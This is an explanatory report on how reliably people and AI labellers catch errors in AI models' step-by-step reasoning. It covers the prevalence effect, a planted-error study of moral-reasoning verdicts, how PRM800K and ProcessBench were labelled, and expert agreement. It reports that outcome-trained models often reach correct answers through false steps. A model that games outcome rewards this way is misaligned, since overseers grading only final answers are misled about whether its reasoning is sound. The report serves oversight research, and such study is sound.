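The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn.

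Part of the explanation is that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. Searchers may also need more evidence before they report a target. In one experiment, researchers improved detection by inserting bursts of trials with many targets and giving participants feedback, but false alarms also rose.

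Traces with right answers are less likely to contain errors. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics set, every trace with a wrong answer contained a false step, but only about one in six traces with right answers did. If the prevalence effect applies to reading, a reviewer who reads only traces with right answers will gradually become less likely to notice errors, even without knowing that the answers are right. Outcome bias and belief bias, by contrast, could affect how a reviewer judges the very first trace.

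The effect should be weak in a study like VAIR, where two-thirds of the solutions were flawed. It would be strongest for models that seldom make mistakes, so as models improve, their remaining errors could become harder for people to catch. Its size is uncertain, because looking for a knife in an X-ray image is quite different from following an argument.

### Planted errors in AI moral reasoning

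Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied how people read an AI model's reasoning when they agree or disagree with its verdict. They recruited 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, both from 1 to 7.

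The 400 situations came from a collection called MORALISE, which labels each one as acceptable or unacceptable. For every situation, the researchers prepared one item whose verdict matched the label and one whose verdict did not. They left some of the reasoning clean and planted one of three errors in the rest:

- For an *omission*, they removed a sentence that the verdict relied on and smoothed over the gap.
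- For a *contradiction*, they reversed the main claim of such a sentence, so that it clashed with an earlier one.
- For a *hallucination*, they put in a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supported.

Two annotators checked a sample of 120 altered items and found the intended error in about 96%.

| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ | Mean agreement | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
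| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

All three d′ values use the same false-alarm rate of 15.5%. The value for omissions is about half that for the other errors. Unlike a contradiction or hallucination, an omission gives the reader no sentence to object to. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they weren't overlooking an error. Omissions were the most common fault in the reasoning that six AI models produced without any planted errors.

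The study measured only whether people said there was an error, so some of those counted as detecting it were probably objecting to a different sentence. About one participant in six reported an error even when the reasoning had none.

#### Agreement, trust and tone

Agreement with a verdict correlated with trust (0.82). Flagging an error correlated with lower agreement (−0.29) and lower trust (−0.45). Park and colleagues say that their findings do not show that agreement causes people to pay less attention. The correlation of −0.29 is weak, corresponding to about 8% of the variation. Participants also answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have reduced their agreement.

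Participants who missed a planted error gave ratings close to those for clean reasoning, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. Those who flagged an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues also counted how often a missed error went with high agreement or high trust. For omissions, they report 27.5% in the main analysis, but 42% and 35% when they separate right and wrong verdicts. The exact share is unclear because these figures can't be reconciled.

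The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning, making some of it hedged ("might", "perhaps") and some confident ("definitely", "obvious"). Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of hedged items, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that confidence suppresses scrutiny. However, the three rates average about 46%, compared with about 58% for flawed reasoning alone, so the tone figures evidently include the clean items. A confident tone may have made people less willing to flag any reasoning, sound or flawed, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

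#### Right and wrong verdicts

The most relevant results are in the appendix, where Park and colleagues separate the verdicts that matched the MORALISE label from those that did not. Each d′ value below uses the false-alarm rate for the same kind of verdict.

| Reasoning | Flagged, right verdict | d′, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | – | 27% | – |
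| Omission | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |

People caught far fewer planted errors when the verdict was right. Detection of contradictions, for example, fell from 82% to 55%. But they also flagged far less of the clean reasoning, so d′, which measures how well they told flawed reasoning from sound, was higher for right verdicts. The right verdict seems to have made people more reluctant to call something an error, with no sign that it made them worse at telling the two apart.

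The higher d′ is not good evidence that a right verdict helps people detect errors, though. With 800 people spread over eight conditions, the 4% represents about four people. A sample this small cannot rule out a true rate of 9%, which would eliminate the advantage for contradictions and hallucinations. The 27% may also be misleading. A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so someone who is sure the verdict is wrong can reasonably infer an error somewhere without finding it. Such participants would have flagged clean reasoning that came with a wrong verdict, and the study would have counted this as a false alarm.

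The students in Evans and colleagues' experiments could not use that shortcut, because they had to accept the premises and judge only whether the conclusion followed. This may be why believable conclusions reduced d′ in those experiments but not in this one.

Participants were randomly assigned to right or wrong verdicts, so this comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. But the reasoning also had to differ between the verdicts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict itself. A model may write less convincing steps when it has to support an unpopular verdict.

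These moral questions also have no objective right answer, so a "right" verdict is one that matches the consensus of the people who labelled the collection. Participants mostly shared that consensus, since their average agreement with clean reasoning was 5.86 for right verdicts and 2.54 for wrong ones. The study therefore measures the effect of a verdict that people find acceptable, which may differ from the effect of a mathematical answer that matches a key. Because each person saw only one item, nobody could learn how common the errors were, so the drop in detection can't be a prevalence effect that built up during the task.

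### When relying on the answer is reasonable

A right answer is evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. In the physics set, 107 of the 237 traces (45%) contained a false step, but only 24 of the 154 traces with right answers (15.6%) did. Knowing that the answer is right therefore cuts the chance of a false step by about two-thirds, so reviewers have good reason to take it into account.

A correct final answer also justifies a higher threshold for flagging a trace. A reviewer who considers missed errors and false alarms equally bad should flag a trace whenever an error is more likely than not. The whole physics set has 130 sound traces and 107 flawed ones, so a suspicious feature in the working justifies a flag only if it is at least 130/107, or 1.2, times as likely to appear in a flawed trace as in a sound one. The traces with right answers include 130 sound ones and 24 flawed ones,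 so the feature must be at least 5.4 times as likely. A careful reviewer would therefore flag fewer sound traces and fewer flawed ones when the answer is right, as Park and colleagues' participants did.

This advice can reverse when missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. If it is five times as bad, the required ratio for right-answer traces drops from 5.4 to about 1.1. The reviewer should then be slightly more ready to flag a trace than someone who does not know the answer and weighs the two mistakes equally.

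The same kind of calculation, an application of *Bayes' theorem*, gives the chance that a trace still contains an error after passing review. If b is the share of traces with an error (the *base rate*), h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance of an error after passing = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose reviewers flag 74.5% of flawed traces and 16.9% of sound ones, as in the VAIR experiment. If they check 1,000 right-answer traces and 15.6% are flawed, they miss about 40 of the 156 flawed traces and pass about 701 of the 844 sound ones, so about 5% of the traces they pass contain an error. If 51.8% are flawed, the same reviewers miss 132 of 518 flawed traces and pass about 401 of 482 sound ones, and about 25% of the traces they pass contain an error.

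These figures come from different populations and only illustrate the calculation. The hit and false-alarm rates come from adults grading grade-school arithmetic. The 15.6% comes from recent models answering expert-level physics questions, and the 51.8% from 2024 models solving the hardest mathematics problems in ProcessBench. The VAIR participants would almost certainly do worse on either set. The prevalence effect is another reason to doubt that the hit rate would stay the same if the base rate changed.

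A high threshold for flagging errors makes passing review much less informative. When the verdict was right, Park and colleagues' participants flagged 31% of omissions and 4% of clean reasoning. At those rates, if 15.6% of traces contained an error before review, about 12% of those that passed would still contain one. Review would have removed only about a quarter of the original risk. This might be acceptable if errors are harmless, but anyone who relies on the review should know how much risk remains.

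In their account of outcome bias, Baron and Hershey consider it fair to use an outcome as a clue to something the judge cannot see, such as what a physician knew about a patient. When the judge already has all the relevant information, the outcome should not affect the verdict on the decision. Similarly, a right answer is fair evidence about a step that the reviewer cannot follow or has no time to check, but it does not justify a step that the reviewer has examined and found to be false, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

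How much a right answer should reassure a reviewer also depends on how often right answers come with flawed steps. Among the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, flaws were about 15 times as common for the hardest problems as for grade-school ones. A reviewer who finds a right answer equally reassuring in both cases is making a mistake, however attentively they read. So is a reviewer who treats their own agreement with an answer as if a reliable answer key had confirmed it.

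How much a reviewer should rely on the answer also depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who only wants to use an answer, and can reliably confirm it, hardly needs the reasoning. But step labels used to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, are useful only if they add information that the final answer doesn't provide, because training can already use that answer. A labeller who marks a doubtful step as correct because the answer is right adds no such information.

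## How was PRM800K labelled, and what can its labels show?

Much of the research on process reward models started from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human-written step labels that OpenAI released in 2023. It is less useful for measuring how well people find wrong steps than its size suggests, because the labellers knew the correct answer to every problem and most of the solutions they read had reached a wrong answer.

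### DeepMind's smaller forerunner

A year earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had people read solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and label the steps. They needed these labels to find out whether models trained only on final answers reason worse than models trained on steps (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022).

Their annotators saw the problem, GSM8K's own worked solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step with a major mistake, defined as an incorrect statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers counted every step before the mark as correct and the rest as incorrect. *AutoPRM* (2024) reused the procedure.

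To qualify as PRM800K labellers, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. These solutions were chosen because three of the researchers agreed on where the mistake was. Only 21 of 91 candidates joined the pool. VAIR's graders, by contrast, never had to identify the faulty step.

The main comparison covered ten models, five of which are shown in the table. For each model, two people read each of 200 solutions that reached the right answer. Each model attempted a problem 96 times and then chose one attempt, either by taking the most common answer or with the help of a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions.

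| Training | How the model chose its solution | Wrong final answers | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process: imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
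| Process | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but after outcome training, more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he uses 6 a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

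The last column is less reliable than it looks, because each figure is an average over two readers who often disagreed. In the first row, both readers found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. Across all ten models, the averages were 2.4% and 13.6%, so both readers flagged fewer than one in five of the right-answer solutions that at least one of them flagged.

Uesato and colleagues also report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.915 for identifying the first wrong step in the training solutions, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had already used the same solutions to remove four annotators who often disagreed with others. For the seemingly easier task of judging whether a solution with a correct final answer contained any error,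 kappa was only 0.34.

Readers of solutions with right answers still gave the same verdict 87% of the time. But most of these solutions were sound, and two readers who each flagged 11% of them at random would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues think mistakes are usually fairly clear-cut in solutions with wrong answers and more subtle in those with right answers. Some of the flags were also poor. One annotator marked a blank line as the first error in a solution the researchers considered correct.

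### What a PRM800K labeller did

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH collection and gathered about 80 times as many labels. A version of GPT-4, trained to put each step on its own line, wrote the solutions, so they were already divided into steps.

Labellers saw the problem, the correct final answer and the solution, and rated each line positive, neutral or negative. The paper's screenshot of the interface shows the answer right after the question.

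The paper defines the three labels twice, and the definitions don't match.

| Label | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct and reasonable | Meets the standard for neutral and also makes progress |
| Neutral | Ambiguous, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor but valid suggestion | Appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify |
| Negative | Incorrect or unreasonable | Everything else |

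A line that only restates the question is positive by the first definition and neutral by the second. A correct calculation that is hard to check could be positive by the first but is negative by the second. The instructions for the project's main phase were close to the appendix. Labellers had to reject a step if the model had explained it so poorly that they would need pencil and paper to check it. A negative label therefore doesn't always mean that the step contains an error.

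The distinction between positive and neutral labels mattered less. When Lightman and colleagues used the finished reward model to pick solutions, counting neutral steps as positive gave 78.2% correct answers, and counting them as negative gave 77.4%.

In one PRM800K record, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. Its first two lines only state a plan, and the labeller rated both neutral. The third line writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000, and the labeller rated it negative. The labeller also rated four alternative versions of that line. The task then ended, after about four and a half minutes, with the other 13 lines of the solution unlabelled.

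Lightman and colleagues chose to stop labelling a solution at its first negative step to keep the comparison with outcome feedback simple. For a correct solution, both kinds of feedback show that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where it is. Stopping early also saved labelling time.

PRM800K is less useful for testing whether a model can find an error. When Zheng and colleagues compared ProcessBench with earlier test sets, they counted only 90 PRM800K solutions as usable for this purpose. In the larger part of PRM800K's test set, the solutions all break off at the first wrong step, which reveals where the error is.

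Early stopping also works poorly for long reasoning traces. Yang, He and colleagues object in *Beyond the First Error* that such methods treat everything after the first error as wrong, although models now often notice a mistake and recover, as some did in the physics traces. PRM800K's labels cannot show whether a labeller would have recognised such a recovery.

### Why most of the solutions were wrong

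OpenAI collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total, labellers built each solution together with the model. At each point they rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a step rated positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all the steps were bad, labellers could write their own. 85.1% of these solutions ended correctly, but the suggested steps were repetitive, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress.

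In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance. In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated many solutions per problem and scored them with their best process reward model so far. They gave labellers the highest-scoring solutions among those with a wrong final answer, and retrained the reward model on the new labels before the next round.

Lightman and colleagues call these *convincing wrong-answer* solutions, meaning that the reward model rates them highly. Even the final version of the model missed the mistake in one solution to a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to swap matching balls, one for each colour, out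 of 30 possible swaps, and gives 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received, and he can return either one, so the answer is 1/3.

The researchers made this choice for efficiency, because labelling solutions with obvious errors does little to improve a reward model. If a solution has a high score and a wrong answer, the reward model must have overrated at least one step, and a label can correct that. The researchers estimated that favouring convincing solutions, most of them with wrong answers, made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The estimate came from a simulation in which their best reward model stood in for human labellers.

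As a result, only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions ended correctly. The researchers had deliberately inserted some of these, and others were included because the automatic grader had marked a right answer wrong. The percentage may count only solutions that labellers followed through to a correct end, but there can't have been many others with right answers, because the selection targeted wrong ones.

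The two phases produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, the researchers dropped labels from quality checks and from solutions that a labeller could not finish labelling, leaving about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If the overall rate of 14.2% held for these solutions, roughly 10,000 of them reached the correct answer. Lightman and colleagues don't report how often labellers found a bad step in a solution with a correct answer.

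### How OpenAI checked its labellers

Before joining the second phase, every labeller had to rate 30 solutions for which the researchers had already decided which steps it was reasonable to call incorrect. The researchers admitted those who matched these gold labels at least 75% of the time. In each later round, they mixed in another 10 to 20 such problems without announcing them. They used the results to remove labellers whose work had got worse and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

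This is a sensible system, but the entrance test was not very strict. If each of the 30 solutions counts as either right or wrong, a labeller had to match the gold labels on 23 of them to pass. Someone who would match only 70% of the time in the long run would still pass in about 28% of attempts, so the later checks were needed to catch such people.

The paper also doesn't report how often labellers agreed with each other. The released files include the quality-control solutions and identify each labeller by a code, so other researchers could calculate agreement on those solutions. They couldn't do this for most of the data set, because only one person labelled most solutions.

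### What knowing the answer does to the labels

OpenAI showed its labellers the final answer because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. It withheld the worked solution to avoid biasing them towards one route. DeepMind's experience supports withholding the solution. Uesato and colleagues there at first asked annotators, who could see a worked solution, to rewrite each mistaken step. Some of the rewrites stayed too close to that solution, even when the model had been following a different but valid method.

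However, seeing the final answer also influences labellers. When a solution ends in 320,000 and the screen shows the correct answer as 40,000, the labeller knows there is an error and can keep looking until they find it. The labels therefore record where people located errors they already knew about, and can't show how often the same people would have noticed those errors unprompted.

For the minority of solutions with right answers, outcome bias and belief bias could instead make a labeller lenient. OpenAI's instructions guarded against this to some extent by requiring the final answer to follow clearly from the reasoning. One of their examples was a proof that the solutions of x² + x = 0 are integers. The proof divides by x to get x = −1, then concludes that all solutions are integers. The conclusion is true, since the other solution, 0, is also an integer, but OpenAI rated the last line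 bad because the proof never deals with that case. It is unknown whether labellers applied the rule consistently.

Errors were common in the solutions that PRM800K's labellers reviewed, so the prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare, should have been weak. Errors are much rarer in a strong model's output, so even a perfect score on OpenAI's quality checks would be weak evidence of how well someone reviewing that output will do.

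### What the labels achieved

The labels worked very well as training data. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems and had a reward model choose one per problem. The process reward model, trained on the labels, scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained on final answers did clearly worse, and only slightly better than *majority voting*, which takes the most common answer. The process model's lead widened as the number of solutions grew.

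The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question. The process model got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Many researchers concluded from these scores, now dated, that step labels were worth having.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the outcome model had trained on different solutions, and at least ten times as many. So they ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model labelled the same solutions in different ways to train smaller models. Step labels again produced better results than outcome labels. Among the outcome labels, marking a solution correct only if every step looked sound worked better than checking the final answer. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right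 answer by incorrect reasoning, which the answer check marks as correct.

All these tests graded the chosen solution by its final answer. They show that step labels help a model find right answers, but give very little evidence of whether the labels are accurate or the chosen solutions were sound.

### Labels estimated from outcomes

People are expensive, so researchers soon looked for ways to label steps automatically. The most popular method came from *Math-Shepherd* (2023). It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a model, called the *completer*, finish it several times. If the completions tend to reach the known correct answer, the step was probably good. *SCAN* (2025) writes the estimate for step t as

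ĉₜ = (number of completions with the right answer) / k

where k is the number of completions. Many projects turn this into a yes-or-no label by calling the step correct if at least one completion succeeds. *Math-Shepherd* reports that such labels were 86% accurate on GSM8K with four completions per step.

The method has outcome bias because it judges a step entirely by the final answers that follow it. Suppose a solution wrongly cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which happens to be correct. Nearly every completion from there will end in 1/4, so the step gets a top score. A sound step in a very hard problem may get a score of zero because the completer can't finish the solution.

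The yes-or-no version can't distinguish these cases. If a completer has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight completions will succeed. That chance is the same whether the step was a mistake that the completer sometimes repairs or a correct step towards a solution it rarely finds. *SCAN* attributes most of the wrong estimates to the completer's limits, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the labels as noisy and highly sensitive to the model that generates the completions.

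Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from the Alibaba team that made ProcessBench, compared the different kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels, and measured how well it located first errors in ProcessBench and how often it picked a right answer from eight attempts. The ProcessBench score is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it accepted as correct.

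| Source of the labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| An AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Outcome estimates by Zhang and colleagues | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Outcome estimates from *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, despite having the fewest training samples. It had no such advantage at picking right answers, where all four models did slightly worse than majority voting (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues explain that outcome estimates teach a model to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, not to judge whether a step is correct.

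The gap also depended on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the outcome estimates scored higher than the human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the hardest source, they scored 19.8 against 44.3. This fits the fact that a far larger share of Omni-MATH's right answers come from flawed solutions. When right answers nearly always come from right steps, as in GSM8K, checking the answer is a good substitute for reading the steps.

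PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and those in the other datasets came from different models, so the datasets differ in more than the source of their labels. Comparing the AI judge with the team's own outcome estimates isolates the effect of label source better, because both were used to label the same 860,000 solutions.

ProcessBench has 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The model trained on PRM800K correctly identified the first wrong step in about 174 of them, or 33%, and the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* did so in about 19, or 4%. Zhang and colleagues report 38.2% and 3.8%, but those averages give the seven GSM8K solutions as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH.

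Although PRM800K contains few right answers, the model trained on it located the first error in 50% of the flawed MATH solutions with right answers and about 48% of those with wrong answers. The *Math-Shepherd* model located it in 10% and about 21%, respectively. A false line of algebra looks much the same whatever the final answer, so a model can apparently learn to recognise it from solutions with wrong answers. PRM800K's labels can therefore teach a model something about flawed steps in solutions with right answers, though they can't show how often people catch those steps.

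Human labels soon lost their lead. Zhang and colleagues improved the automatic labels by keeping only the solutions for which the AI judge and the outcome estimate put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the data. A model of the same size trained on these filtered labels reached an F1 score of 73.5.

### How many labels are wrong?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic re-check of PRM800K. The closest thing is a remark in *VersaPRM* (2025), which used an AI labeller for questions from many subjects. In a manual check based on 30 questions, people agreed with 83% of the labeller's verdicts that a trace was entirely correct. *VersaPRM* describes this as comparable to the accuracy of human-labelled sets such as PRM800K, but the check did not measure PRM800K's accuracy.

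There is better evidence that mistakes in such labels would matter. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random and trained models on the result. The usual kind of process reward model, which directly outputs a score for each step, was highly sensitive to the flipped labels. A kind that writes a critique first was more robust. Unlike these random flips, people's mistakes probably cluster on the subtle steps, where good training examples matter most.

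Recent projects that label steps automatically check samples by hand. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 outcome-based labels for a model that writes software tests and corrected 46 of them, or 10%. Because the checkers started from existing labels, they may have left some doubtful ones unchanged. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information, the researchers labelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with the AI labeller on 84% of the steps. That figure is hard to interpret without a correction for chance. DeepMind's readers agreed 87% of the time about solutions with right answers, but their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.34.

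Human labelling has since become much more laborious because the mathematics is harder. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a set of step labels on open-ended problems at the limit of what models can do. Most of its annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics, each annotation went through three rounds of review, and the project took over 500 hours. The annotators could also see the official solutions, which OpenAI had withheld from its PRM800K labellers.

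## How closely do experts agree on where a solution goes wrong?

To tell whether a reviewer missed an error, researchers first need to know which steps are wrong. In the VAIR experiment and the peer-review trials, they knew where the errors were because they had planted them. For mistakes that models make on their own, researchers usually rely on experts' labels. If the experts disagree, a reviewer who seems to have missed an error may only hold a minority view. *Inter-annotator agreement* measures how often independent annotators give the same label to the same item.

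### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason. If nearly all the solutions are sound, two annotators who seldom flag anything will agree most of the time, whichever solutions they flag. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each flagged items at random at their own overall rate.

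Suppose Ana and Ben each read the same 100 solutions and label each one sound or flawed. The table shows two made-up results, one with few flawed solutions and one with many.

| | Few flaws | Many flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 86 | 46 |
| Only Ana flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only Ben flags | 4 | 4 |
| Both flag | 6 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
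| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |

When flaws are rare, Ana and Ben each flag 10 of the 100 solutions. By chance they would both flag 1% of the solutions and both pass 81%, so pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. The lower kappa is justified because they both flag only 6 of the 14 solutions that either flags, compared with 46 of 54 when flaws are common. DeepMind's readers had the same problem with solutions that reached the right answer.

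Two annotators can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong, because both can overlook the same missing step or be reassured by the same answer key. For example, in *FindTheFlaws*, a group of expert-labelled data sets, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two doctors answer each of 319 multiple-choice medical exam questions with an AI model's written answer in front of them. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was wrong, according to the exam's key, 80% of the time. The doctors could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

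They chose the same option for 60.8% of the questions, or about 194. On 97 questions neither doctor matched the key, and the reported figures imply that they agreed on about 79 of these, so roughly 40% of their agreements were on an answer that didn't match the key. The key may be wrong in some cases, since it follows American practice and most of the doctors worked in Britain. Both doctors had also read the same argument for the same answer, which may have misled them in the same way.

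### ProcessBench's easier 70%

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics for ProcessBench, and required them to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. The annotators had to identify the first wrong step in each solution or say that it had no errors. They did not have to solve the problems, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve one, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, but told them to keep checking every step.

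Three experts labelled each solution. If they did not all agree, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, stopping once three had given the same label. They discarded the solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total.

| Source of the problems | Flawed: first three unanimous | Flawed: needed five experts | Sound: first three unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
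| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

These percentages cover only the 3,400 solutions that were kept. Overall, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of them. If nearly all of the discarded 30% were dropped because of disagreement, the first three experts were unanimous on only about 46% of the original solutions. More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed five experts to settle the label, which means two of the five disagreed with it.

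The gap in agreement between flawed and sound solutions could arise even if experts took equal care over both. To agree that a solution is sound, experts must all label it "no error", but to agree on where a flawed one goes wrong, they must all notice a problem and pick the same step. Suppose each expert correctly passes 90% of sound solutions, notices a problem in 90% of flawed ones, and picks the step experts most often choose in 90% of those cases. Three such experts working independently would all pass 73% of the sound solutions but all pick that step in 53% of the flawed ones.

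Some of the agreement on sound solutions may also come from experts missing the same error. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions, under 1%, that experts had called sound although the final answer was wrong. In those cases, either the experts had missed an error or the reference answer was mistaken. No similar check exists for solutions with right answers, so if three experts all overlook a flaw in one, ProcessBench counts it as sound and records perfect agreement.

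Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also makes the set easier. Recchia and colleagues measured something close to this effect with AI-written arguments about surgery. Two medical reviewers judged 204 sentences and agreed on 82.4% of them (kappa 0.58). The researchers kept the 168 sentences on which the two agreed and compared those labels with the majority vote of three other experts, which matched 91.1% of them (kappa 0.76). Part of the increase may come from using a majority vote, which is steadier than one person's judgement. Still, the majority vote differed from about 15 of the labels both reviewers had agreed on.

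A reviewer's score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on the solutions the experts could not agree on. Those solutions probably include many subtle flaws, which are where a second reviewer is most needed.

### Physicists and the exact step

Yeadon and colleagues tested their labelling scheme before using it on the physics traces. The lead author labelled nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 other traces, three for each of six questions.

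In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, labelled all 237 by criticising each other's verdicts over several rounds. The table compares agreement between pairs of people in the pilot with agreement between the physicists and the AI labels.

| Judgement | Pairs of people, pilot | Physicists and AI, main study |
|---|---|---|
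| Whether the final answer is right | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step has the first error | 43.4% | 51.4% |
| The same, allowing one step's difference | 64.3% | – |

People agreed well on whether there was an error but poorly on where it was. The pilot is small, and all its traces came from six questions, so the exact percentages could easily have been different, but the main study shows the same pattern. Its 51.4% match rate covers only traces in which the physicists and the AI models both named a step. Picking steps at random would have produced a match 15.1% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance, equivalent to kappa, is about 0.43.

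Yeadon and colleagues give no kappa for agreement on whether a trace contains an error. If the physicists and the AI models each flagged about 45% of the traces, the share that ended up labelled as flawed, then chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.58. That is respectable, but they still disagreed on one trace in five.

The pilot also asked annotators to judge how coherent each trace was and to classify its errors. Agreement on coherence was high, but it carries almost no information because 92.2% of the judgements had the same value. Three-quarters of the error classifications fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions.

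The lead author resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and consulted other AI models in the process. The author decided the labels of 42 traces this way, including 16 of the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step (two-thirds) and 26 of the other 213 (12%). The reference labels are therefore less secure for traces with a right answer and a false step than for the rest.

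Testing reviewers on these traces largely measures how often they agree with one careful physicist. The 16 labels could still be correct, and some of the rulings may have concerned only the location of an error that everyone had noticed.

Uncertain labels also lower the scores of the people and AIs tested against them. On the 19 flawed traces where the physicists and the AI labellers chose the same step as the final label, the AI monitors located the error 38% of the time without seeing the answer, compared with 26% on all flawed traces. Those 19 errors may have been more obvious, but doubtful labels probably account for part of the low overall figure.

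### Medicine, law and code

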